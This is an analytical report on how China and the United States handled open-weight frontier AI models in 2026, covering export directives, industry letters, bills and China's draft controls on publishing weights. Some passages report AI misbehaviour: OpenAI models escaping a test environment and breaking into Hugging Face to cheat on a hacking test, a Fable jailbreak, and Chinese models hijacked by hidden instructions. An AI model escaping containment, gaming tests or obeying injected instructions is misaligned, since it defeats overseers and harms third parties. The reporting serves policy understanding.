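According to Sheehan, the tests required for registration did not cover hacking. Zakaria and Irene Zhang understood that regulators did not formally test for biological risks either. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators said that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. He found comparatively little attention to chemical, biological or nuclear misuse.

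There were signs of change in July 2026, when MiniMax had to add safeguards against generating malicious code after a CAC campaign on AI applications. Sheehan expected the regulator to add hacking tests to the existing procedure, which would be easier than building a new one. Paul Triolo, one of Graylin's co-authors, was also impressed by the growth of Chinese safety research. He said the Shanghai AI Laboratory had the technical ability to evaluate advanced models, partly because it trains its own. But he found little public evidence that the laboratory could legally demand a company's unreleased model or that its findings affected official approval. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* similarly concluded that China lacked an evaluator with clear authority over the risks of frontier AI.

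Officials may learn more through informal contact with companies than the written procedure suggests. Sheehan said that the CAC was constantly in touch with companies and, a year or two earlier, had been calling their policy staff to weekly meetings. At one, officials wanted to discuss the Hollywood writers' strikes. Sheehan thought it would be self-destructive for a Chinese company to publish a much more dangerous model without warning the regulator. Xu said that no company had ever released a model to the public without giving notice or registering.

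Zakaria was less confident, arguing that officials would recognise an unusually dangerous model only if its developer told them about it and they believed the developer. Irene Zhang replied that the CAC was probably close enough to the companies to have some idea of what their models could do.

She is probably right that officials are not entirely surprised, but they cannot learn from regular meetings what a company has not measured. Sheehan said that Chinese developers tested for extreme risks much less, and less skilfully, than American ones. Ottinger got the impression from Chinese researchers that they would make models only as safe as the law required, because they were short of computing power. Chinese officials could at least read the British and American assessment of K3's hacking ability before its weights came out.

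### Why the risks seemed tolerable

Webster doubts that Chinese officials saw much danger in dissidents using open models, though foreign observers often expected a government so concerned with control to stop open releases for that reason. People in China have to verify their identity to use the large online platforms, which the authorities monitor closely. The best models need hardware that can cost millions of dollars, and they have some political restrictions trained into the weights. A dissident who managed to run one privately would still have trouble reaching many people without being traced.

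Hacking is a more serious worry, because criminals or foreign governments could use Chinese models against China. But Chinese systems were already vulnerable. The US government had access to better American models, so a Chinese release gave it little new. Webster argues that a model makes a decisive difference to other attackers only if they already have the skill, computing power and motive to attack China and just need a better model. Ottinger added that the Chinese state had been collecting unknown software flaws for years and was used to there being plenty of them.

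This reasoning is more convincing about spies than about criminals. Irene Zhang mentioned the scam operations in Myanmar that want Chinese citizens' personal data. These groups lack a government's tools, and a cheap model that helped them break into databases could do a lot of harm in China without threatening the state. Officials apparently judged that models up to K3 had not worsened this problem enough to outweigh the benefits of publishing.

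Webster points out that a ban on publishing weights is only one possible response to the risk of biological weapons. Officials could instead require companies to remove dangerous information from training data or train models to refuse certain requests. They might consider these measures sufficient, though many foreign experts would not, because people who have the weights can undo some of them.

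Chinese officials could also hold off on restrictions because their companies were behind. With American models about six months ahead, any new danger would probably appear in the United States first, giving Beijing time to block a similar Chinese release or demand changes to it. Several Chinese experts made this point to Webster. But some officials were already considering earlier action. In July 2026, the month of Xi's speech, Reuters reported that the authorities had been talking with the companies that make the most advanced Chinese models about limiting foreign access to those models.

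## Washington's restrictions and proposals in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it declined to sell to the public because it thought the model was too good at hacking. The model had already found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, as Willison noted in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Anthropic gave Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and other organisations access so that they could look for flaws in their own products first, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026).

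Anthropic made this decision itself and could reverse it at any time because it kept the weights. Two months later, the government imposed a much blunter one. By then Anthropic had two newer models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and was selling Fable widely, with safeguards meant to block most hacking requests.

### The directive of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company switched both models off for everyone that evening because it had no quick way to block only foreigners. Its less powerful models stayed available.

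The letter did not explain the security concern. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company believed officials had heard of a way to jailbreak Fable that essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Cyber Security News (2026) reported that Amazon executives and National Security Agency reviewers had raised the alarm.

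Anthropic replied that the jailbreak added little risk. It said the flaws found this way were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It also said no developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling models over one narrow example would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the government had given the company only verbal evidence and had published none, so outsiders could not check who was right.

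The letter's legal basis was also weak. The Commerce Department often sends private letters telling a company that it needs a licence to deal with particular customers, especially for chips going to China. As Egan pointed out, this letter was unusual because it covered every foreigner. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power to impose interim controls on new technologies essential to national security. The other is a power to require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. It is hard to see how the second power justifies a rule that covers all foreigners, including Canadians.

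The department had also treated access through an API as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that providing access to cloud software was not an export as long as the user received no technology or source code. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors did not think the department already had it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

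Access returned in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic could then supply that model to American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Access to Fable returned on 30 June, when a third letter ended the requirement for both models after 18 days. Ending the requirement did not settle whether access to a hosted model is an export.

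The government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. In a 26 June announcement, which Mayer Brown quotes without naming the company, OpenAI said it had previewed its new models to the government. At the government's request, it would release them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It called this a short-term step towards a wider release within weeks. OpenAI was formally free to refuse, but the Anthropic letter two weeks earlier gave it good reason to agree.

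Neither measure limited the publication of weights. Anthropic and OpenAI kept the weights of these models private, and the government was deciding who could use them on the companies' servers. That is why the directive took effect so quickly, which an order against published weights could not have done.

Officials issued the directive because someone might get around some of Fable's safeguards. Anyone with an open-weight model can try to remove its safeguards altogether, so the same reasoning, applied consistently, would rule out publishing the weights of any model as capable as Fable. The department never drew that conclusion, and nobody was offering weights for a model that capable in June.

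It remained unclear how the government's later system would treat open weights. On 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government over the release of frontier models. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the result as a "de facto" licensing system. The administration had still not published the framework, and outsiders did not know which models it covered.

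The directive may have helped Chinese developers a little. Experts told Axios (*China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, 2026) that improvised decisions about access were undermining Washington's effort to sell American AI abroad, just as cheap Chinese models were becoming harder to ignore.

### Kimi K3 and the open letter

*Washington confronts China's open-source models* (Albergotti, 2026), published on 15 July, reported that people in Washington had been expecting a White House move on Chinese open-weight models for weeks. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 the next day. About a week later, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration was considering sanctions and the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist.

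Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* lists several other ideas that officials floated. The government could declare a national emergency and restrict commercial transactions involving Chinese models, ban the models from government systems, or require companies to disclose that they used them. Intelligence agencies and financial regulators could send warning letters, and Congress could summon companies to hostile hearings. A more unusual proposal was to use export controls to limit what American companies could obtain from abroad.

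A security incident that month gave opponents of a ban an example of how open weights can help defenders. During a hacking test, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face to cheat on the test. Hugging Face tried to investigate with hosted frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved sending them real attack code. The company instead ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, cited this as one reason not to ban foreign open-weight models outright. However, a closed model with special access for defenders might also have worked.

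On 24 July, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and 22 others released an open letter. They argued that open weights let small companies and universities build on advanced models without training their own, and give customers more control over their data and less dependence on one supplier. They said that concentrating AI in a few closed models creates single points of failure. They asked the government to widen access to computing power, invest in shared data and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defended distillation as a normal technique and asked for narrow legal remedies for unlawful uses of it.

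The letter does not mention China, although Chinese models had caused the dispute. The omission made the letter easier to sign. A company could support it because it wanted to publish its own weights, wanted to use Kimi K3, or disliked regulation.

Nearly everyone involved had a commercial interest:

| Party | The letter | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Signed | Sells the chips that people need to run open-weight models |
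| Microsoft | Signed | Rents out servers on which customers run them |
| Google and Amazon | Signed later | Also rent out servers, though Google sells leading closed models too |
| Meta and Mistral | Signed | Have published weights of their own |
| Hugging Face | Signed | Runs a business around sharing models |
| DoorDash | Signed later | Buys AI for its food-delivery service, so cheap models lower its costs |
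| OpenAI | Signed later | Earns most of its money from closed models but has also published weights |
| Anthropic | Did not sign | Sells closed models that compete with open-weight ones |

Besides selling chips to users of Chinese models, Nvidia had invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American start-up that also signed and that released its first open-weight model, Beam, in early October. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, observes that Nvidia profits when more people run AI models, whoever made them.

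OpenAI and Google are the most interesting signatories because restrictions on open models would hurt some of their cheapest competitors. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that both held back at first and signed over the following weekend. Their support is some evidence, though fairly weak, that the case for open weights is not just self-interest, since they gave up little by signing and Anthropic had drawn a lot of criticism for refusing. Uren also repeats a claim by an anonymous source close to the administration that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months.

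### Amodei's reply

Anthropic was by then the most prominent company that had not signed. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, was among those who accused it of using safety to protect its business. Amodei replied on 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights. He wrote that Anthropic had never asked for a ban on open-weight models, and he proposed three other measures:

1. The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling. He argued that China could not build better models than America's without American chips.
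2. It should act against industrial-scale distillation, which he thought could bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, though not past it.
3. Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should go through mandatory tests for hacking, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

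All three measures would probably help Anthropic commercially. The first two would slow its Chinese competitors, and a large company with its own safety staff can afford the third more easily than most. Anthropic had also supported these measures for a long time, including when it had fewer Chinese competitors.

Amodei and the signatories agreed on more than their public dispute suggested. He accepted that open weights increase access, competition and customer control, and both sides preferred targeted measures against unlawful distillation. But he read the letter as claiming that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and necessarily help defenders more than attackers, and he rejected both claims. The signatories had written more cautiously that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety.

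They disagreed mainly about when the government should act. The signatories wanted protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Amodei wanted tests before release, because nobody can withdraw published weights after they cause harm. His argument is stronger on this point, at least for models that might help someone make a biological weapon. Waiting for demonstrated harm makes more sense for a hosted model that the developer can switch off.

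Amodei did not say what should happen when an open-weight model fails a test, but Anthropic had said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process. Anthropic can fairly say that it opposes a ban on open-weight models as a category, but the two positions together would forbid some of them. Amodei also mentioned research on training models in separate modules, which might one day make it easier to leave dangerous abilities out of a published file.

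### Testing, market access and bans

Several people looked for options between a ban and doing nothing. The former State Department official who wrote in Just Security about slow government testing proposed that CAISI regularly test Chinese models, preferably with allied governments, and publish the results. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, would then turn the tests into voluntary standards covering issues such as hidden backdoors, resistance to malicious instructions and political bias. Cloud companies and large customers might adopt the standards first, and government contracts could later make them binding, as happened with an earlier NIST standard for protecting sensitive information.

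As a last step, the Commerce Department could use its programme for foreign technology in American supply chains to bar American companies from hosting Chinese models or sending requests to Chinese APIs. The official cites two precedents. In 2024 the department banned the products of one Russian company, the antivirus maker Kaspersky, and in January 2025 it banned a whole category of Chinese technology in internet-connected cars. Restrictions on AI models could likewise target a single company or a whole category.

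Some evidence supports the security concerns. CrowdStrike, a security company that signed the July letter, found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write seriously flawed code when a prompt touched on subjects that are politically sensitive in China. CAISI found Chinese models easier to hijack with instructions hidden in the material they read. Running the weights on a company's own servers keeps data out of China but doesn't fix these problems. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told Semafor that safety depends on who owns and operates the server. She is right about data, but the server's owner can't tell from the file alone how the model will behave.

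*Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes the more even-handed approach of requiring every capable model to pass tests before entering the American market. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons and escape from human control, and officials could withdraw approval if later tests revealed a problem. China already tests foreign models, mainly for political content, so it would have little ground for complaint. The article adds that if Anthropic thinks Moonshot stole its technology, it should take the case to the International Trade Commission, which can keep infringing products out of the country, rather than rely on national-security powers.

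In practice, both proposals would mainly constrain hosts and businesses, because it is much harder to stop a person from downloading an untested model from a foreign server.

Few people argued publicly for the most drastic option, a ban on private companies using Chinese weights. KrASIA reported that the Trump administration had floated such a ban and that American technology companies, large and small, had protested.

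### What the government did

The clearest action applied only to federal civilian agencies, which the Department of Homeland Security ordered to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. The order dates from 24 July, the same day as the open letter, but the government did not publish it in the Federal Register until 20 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026), the order exempts national-security systems and lets agencies ask for exceptions. It relies on a 2018 law on federal purchasing security.

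The order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", whereas most of the 2025 device bans were about DeepSeek's app. It would probably apply to a contractor that builds a product on downloaded DeepSeek weights and runs it in Virginia. Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026) quotes a BBC report that the department did not say which threats justified the order. The only Chinese developers the order covers are DeepSeek and its affiliates, so it leaves out Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, whose models were closer to the frontier.

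China's commerce ministry called the order discriminatory and promised "all necessary measures" to protect Chinese companies, Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reported. The ministry also objected to recent American sanctions over alleged trade-secret theft. It did not name the sanctioned companies, so it is unclear whether any of them publishes model weights.

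By mid-October, the administration had not carried out Bessent's threat to use the Entity List. In July, it had seemed certain to Uren that the administration would add some Chinese technology companies. Zhou found that the administration had listed no developer of open-weight models over distillation and had issued no comprehensive policy on distillation. The hesitation began before K3. MEXC's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026) reproduces a news report from 18 June, which said that the government had held off adding DeepSeek and had not updated the list since October 2025, the longest gap in over a decade.

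Adding a company to the Entity List might have less effect than the threat implied. The list restricts what Americans may export to a company, but it does not forbid anyone to download what the company publishes. Z.ai was already on the list, under its former name Zhipu, when it released GLM-5.3 in August, the strongest open-weight hacking model available at the time. A listing can still make chips harder to obtain, which may delay a company's next model.

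American companies also acted against distillation themselves. In October Anthropic introduced defences such as preventing users from editing a conversation's history to extract the model's reasoning. It said these had cut the amount of reasoning outsiders could extract by 90–99%, and that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts. Zhou reports that Sacks thought such defences might reduce the need for the government to intervene. In November the Commerce Department tightened its rules on chips and foreign data centres, and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* described Chinese developers as suddenly squeezed by the US government and their American rivals.

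### Bills in Congress

Congress concentrated on what the government itself buys. Two proposals from 2026 go further than the DeepSeek order:

- The China FIREWALL Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced on 1 October, would ban federal agencies from using or buying models from "foreign entities of concern". It would also ban software built on those models, with limited exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research.
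- Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for 2027 would ban the Defense Department from using models associated with a list of Chinese companies that includes DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and Tencent. The ban would extend to "derivative models", which take a substantial part of their weights or training outputs from a banned one.

Neither had become law by mid-October. The No Adversarial AI Act, a similar bill from June 2025, would also have kept Chinese models out of federal agencies, according to Trivium China's *US lawmakers propose bill to ban use of Chinese-developed AI models* (2025).

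The rule on derivative models could apply to some American models, because it names distillation as one way a model can be derivative. One unclear case is Inkling, the American open-weight model whose early training data came partly from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Defense Department lawyers would have to decide whether that makes Inkling "substantially" derived from a Chinese model, and they could not tell from the weights alone. Cautious contractors might avoid such models altogether, so a rule about military purchasing could affect how American companies train open models for everyone else.

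Other bills were about hardware. In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a set of export-control measures to close what its members saw as loopholes that gave China access to Nvidia chips and other American technology (Bloomberg Law, *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House*, 2026). The measures could affect Chinese weights only indirectly, by slowing their developers.

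Two proposals covered frontier models in general. The Great American AI Act would put CAISI in charge of a network of vetted auditors who test models. For open weights, such testing would matter mainly if developers had to pass before release, because failing afterwards changes little. The other proposal was a draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The Next Web reported that month that the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That standard seems particularly ill-suited to open weights, because an imminent catastrophe would be hard to prove before release and a court order issued afterwards would come too late.

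On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation. They had requested documents and briefings from DoorDash, Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. The committees found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, mainly because they were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best models, and that the United States had no competitive open alternative at the same price.

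The chairmen compared the models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and Congress later set aside $5 billion to replace. They think AI models will be harder to remove because people can modify them, rename them and build them into other products. The comparison is reasonable as far as tracing the models goes, but downloaded weights, unlike Huawei's equipment, need no parts or updates from their maker.

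The chairmen also warned that Chinese models could no longer be assumed to be six months behind in areas such as hacking. They cited GLM-5.3, which an American developer had found comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete attacks. Mythos Preview was about five months old then, so the example shortens the usual estimate only slightly. They also cited a series of breaches at large South Korean banks in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The breaches are better evidence that criminals use Chinese models than that criminals need frontier models, because DeepSeek's were some way behind the best.

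The committees recommended building American alternatives, finding out where Chinese models are used, sharing information about threats, penalising illicit distillation and working with allies on lasting rules. These recommendations are much closer to the White House's 2025 plan to promote American open models than to a limit on publishing them.

### The free-speech objection

A law that stopped Americans from publishing weights would face a First Amendment challenge, and legal scholars disagree about how strong it would be. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that programmers use source code to communicate ideas to each other, whereas weights are mainly instructions for a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but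 not its weights. An article in Lawfare argues instead that language models are themselves models of expression and have a clear claim to the strongest protection. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a middle position, that weights have some connection to free speech, but not enough to make every safety law suspect. Vagle recommends designing any licensing system with free-speech protections in case the courts decide that weights are speech. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks that recent Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. The First Amendment objection is strongest against a general ban on publication and much weaker against rules on what federal agencies may buy, where Congress has put most of its effort.

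## China's draft export controls on model weights

On 16 October 2026, while Washington was arguing over whether to restrict open weights, the Chinese government published a draft rule under which posting the weights of a very capable model would count as an export and need a licence. The government would issue these licences automatically, and the rule would not apply to weights that are already public. Chinese companies could therefore go on publishing much as before, but the government would have a legal means of stopping them.

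### The talks of June and July

In early July, Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had spent the previous month meeting companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Officials from the state planning agency also attended. According to the report, which The Straits Times carried as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), they discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, both open and closed, including some not yet released. One source said officials also discussed treating the theft or leaking of AI technology as a national-security offence and restricting who could fund AI start-ups. Any limits might cover only future models, and it was unclear whether they would ever take effect.

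Later that month, the Financial Times reported that regulators were also consulting chip companies (Trivium China, *China is still mulling model controls*, 2026).

The best-known option from that summer did not come from the ministry. In May a group of Chinese legal experts had discussed how to regulate open-source AI, and a journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary. They proposed three tiers:

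- Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a simple notice.
- More advanced technology would go through a security review.
- Developers could not release the most sensitive frontier models to the public, or could offer them only inside China.

Reuters cited this as a hint of what officials might do, not as their plan. In July, Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* sensibly advised businesses to stop assuming that every future Chinese model would come with downloadable weights. It suggested watching how the main developers released their next models.

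Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July. In August, Alibaba and Z.ai, which had both attended the ministry's meetings, published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3. These releases suggest that the ministry did not seek an informal freeze while it wrote the rules.

Officials were worried that summer about dangerous models and about losing Chinese technology to foreign buyers. Two of Reuters' sources said the authorities were deeply concerned that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos to attack Chinese software. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, had moved from China to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. In April 2026 China's state planning agency ordered Meta to undo the purchase. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article from a Chinese current-affairs magazine, presents the Manus case as an important push towards the new controls.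 Much of the draft deals with sales of this kind, which pose a different problem from publishing weights because the company takes its engineers and unpublished methods with it.

### The Catalogue

The ministries chose to act through the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which they have revised several times since 2001. The catalogue has two parts, according to the introduction to CSET's translation, *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*. Nobody may export a technology on the prohibited list, but a company may export one on the much longer restricted list if it gets a licence under a procedure set out in other regulations.

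China also has two lists of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Controls on these items are based on China's Export Control Law and cover physical goods as well as technology. The Catalogue is based on foreign-trade law and mostly covers know-how, such as a manufacturing process or a design. The ministries can add a technology to the Catalogue to protect national security, the public interest, public morality, health or the environment, even if the technology has no military use. Until July 2025, for example, the Catalogue included traditional Chinese building techniques.

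The Catalogue generally leaves out products made with a listed technology. A Chinese company can sell solar panels freely even if it needs permission to teach a foreign company how to make them. The draft applies much the same distinction to AI, treating answers from a model running on a Chinese company's servers like a product and the weights like know-how.

CSET saw the addition of battery technologies in 2025 as a sign that China was confident it led the world in them. That explanation fits the solar entries in the new draft better than the AI ones, since Chinese models still trailed American ones by several months. For AI, the ministries seem to have been considering security and technology that Chinese companies might later need to protect.

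### What Announcement No. 48 proposes

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries issued Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026), which proposes adding 40 technologies to the Catalogue: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. The commerce ministry answered questions about the draft the same day, in a text reproduced by the state broadcaster's news service (央视新闻, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026). Of the 40 technologies, 14 would be prohibited from export and 26 restricted. The public had until 15 November to comment.

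An annex contains the detailed entries. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) goes through them item by item and reports that the core technology of a large model would be restricted if the model met any one of three tests:

- Its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it, the same figure as in the Biden administration's control on closed weights.
- It has at least 2 trillion weights.
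- It is among the world's ten most capable models, judged by mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

Separate entries depend on the training data. The draft would prohibit the export of large models trained on China's "core data" and offered as a service. Core data is the most sensitive class in Chinese data law and covers matters such as national security. Models of any size trained on "important data", the class below, would be restricted. An analyst quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) described the prohibition as a ban on "core large models", which is misleading because it depends on a model's training data, not its importance. Officials could also cite these entries to stop a release, and outsiders would find it hard to check their reason because published weights do not reveal what data the developer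 used.

The draft covers more than language models. It would restrict advanced AI agents, defined by abilities such as breaking a job into at least 20 steps, and prohibit the export of agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. It would also restrict designs for AI chips at 14 nanometres or below and technology for running clusters of more than 10,000 chips.

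How the draft treats a restricted model depends on how the model reaches foreign users:

| What the Chinese developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an API, a website, an app or hosted software | Outside the controls |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | Outside the controls |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | Needs a licence, which is meant to be automatic |
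| Runs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Needs a licence, which may be automatic |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Needs an ordinary licence |
| Goes on sharing technology that is already public | Outside the controls |

The ministry said automatic licensing would in effect let companies export as soon as they filed the paperwork. Chinese companies that make chips in foreign factories, do joint research abroad or help write international standards would get the same treatment.

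China's draft is closer to the opposite of the American order against Anthropic, although in July FDD's *Beijing Grapples with Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) had described the idea of Chinese controls as mirroring that order. The American order restricted who could use two hosted models whose weights stayed private, while the Chinese draft covers weights and leaves hosted access alone. The draft also differs from the Biden administration's rule, which exempted published weights. In China a company would need a licence to publish its weights, and they would fall outside the controls only once published under that licence.

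This arrangement suits Beijing's interests, because a company can later withdraw hosted access but not published weights. The ordinary licence for installing a model on foreign servers could inconvenience a company such as Moonshot, which earns money from American hosts. Moonshot would presumably have to apply for one if it wanted to give a host the weights before publishing them. After publication, anyone could install them without Beijing's permission.

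### Which models the tests would catch

All the leading Chinese open-weight models of summer 2026 are exempt because their weights are already public. Applying the tests to them still shows what would happen to similar models in future:

| Model | At least 2 trillion weights? | In the global top ten? | Public before 16 October? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Yes, 2.8 trillion | Probably, at release | Yes |
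| Qwen3.8-Max, text version | Yes, 2.4 trillion | Probably, at release | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | No, 1.6 trillion | Disputable | Yes |
| GLM-5.3 | Probably not | Probably, at release | Yes |
| Ernie 5.0 | Yes | Unclear | No, it is closed |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Yes, 2.8 trillion | Yes, in October | No |

Kimi K3 is over the size limit, so its ranking would not matter. 荣 reaches the same conclusion about Qwen3.8-Max, and notes that Baidu's Ernie 5.0 is also above 2 trillion weights but cannot use the exemption for public technology because Baidu has not published it. Alibaba's exemption presumably covers only the downloadable text version of Qwen3.8-Max, not the hosted version that also accepts images.

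DeepSeek V4 Pro is below the size threshold. 荣 counts it among the global top ten, but the US government's testers had put it about eight months behind the American frontier. Whether it makes the top ten depends on which ranking officials use, how they count, and when they check. A model several months behind could easily fall outside if every version from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google takes a separate place, but most of the large Chinese developers are probably in if each company gets only one. A model could also be in the top ten at launch and out a few months later.

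The draft's numerical criteria are least useful for GLM-5.3. The model is probably below the size threshold, and it was probably in the top ten because it tied with K3 among open models in August. But foreign governments were worried about its hacking ability, which the draft covers in separate entries. These would restrict technology for finding software flaws with AI and prohibit technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI.

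The ministry did not explain when a general-purpose model would count as one of these technologies. If GLM-5.3's successor counted only as a tool for finding flaws, Z.ai would need a licence but could expect to get one automatically. If it counted as a generator of malicious code, publishing it would be illegal, whatever its size. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that when Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, the model built a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts, while Claude Mythos Preview managed 56. A model that programs well can also write malicious code, so a broad interpretation would cover nearly every frontier model. The ministries probably meant specialised systems, but they could reasonably apply the entry to a general model that was exceptionally good at attacks.

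The training-compute test may matter least for now. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active weight per token. K3 has 104 billion active weights, so Moonshot would have had to train it on about 160 trillion tokens to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. Reinforcement learning adds to the compute total, but K3 could well be under the threshold even though it is one of the largest open models in the world. Mixture-of-experts models need little training compute for their size, which may be why the ministries also included a size test.

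The ranking test would be harder to avoid than the size test, because a developer would have to build a worse model rather than just a smaller one. It also needs no updating, because it would cover the best Chinese models as long as they ranked near the top, including any that overtook the American ones.

### The duty already in force

The licensing rules are still a draft, but Announcement No. 48 also contains a registration requirement that took effect on the day the ministries published it. Until the revised Catalogue comes into force, a company must register on the commerce ministry's website before exporting any of the 40 technologies. The requirement applies when a company transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control, and in any other case the ministry specifies. It also covers exports started but not finished by 16 October.

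Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. They must state who will receive it, in which country, for what purpose and at what price. Those questions suit the sale of a factory process better than the release of a file that anyone in the world can download for free.

The announcement requires registration rather than a licence, and describes no step at which officials approve or refuse a registration. For now, this seems to be true even for technologies the ministries want to prohibit. Registration gives the government advance notice of a release, which is useful in itself because Chinese officials had no routine way of learning about a model's more dangerous abilities before its weights were published.

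The first registrations were reported on 22 October, when Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social-media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, wrote in *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with open releases and overseas licensing. A day later, MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had registered the open release and foreign licensing of some of its models, according to Token Runner. The evidence for DeepSeek is thinner. The post does not say which DeepSeek models were involved, and neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions about it, according to Stan (2026) in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*.

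In *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), ChinaTechNews called the registrations an "approval" and asked what they changed, since people abroad were already using DeepSeek. The registrations changed very little for users, but they show that both companies treated publishing weights as an export they had to report. This was not obvious from the list of triggers, which was written mainly for sales and licences.

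Kimi K3.1 Pro was a bigger test of the registration duty, since with 2.8 trillion weights it was clearly large enough to be covered. Moonshot launched it on 23 October, a week after the duty took effect, and published the weights 12 days later, in early November. The wait was about the same as for K3 in July, so registration does not seem to have noticeably delayed the release.

The consultation closed on 15 November. By early December the ministries had apparently not issued a final Catalogue. If so, the registration duty remained in force and the promised automatic licence had not taken effect. The delay is not surprising, because the July 2025 revision took about six months from draft to final text and added far fewer technologies.

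### A closing door or an unused switch

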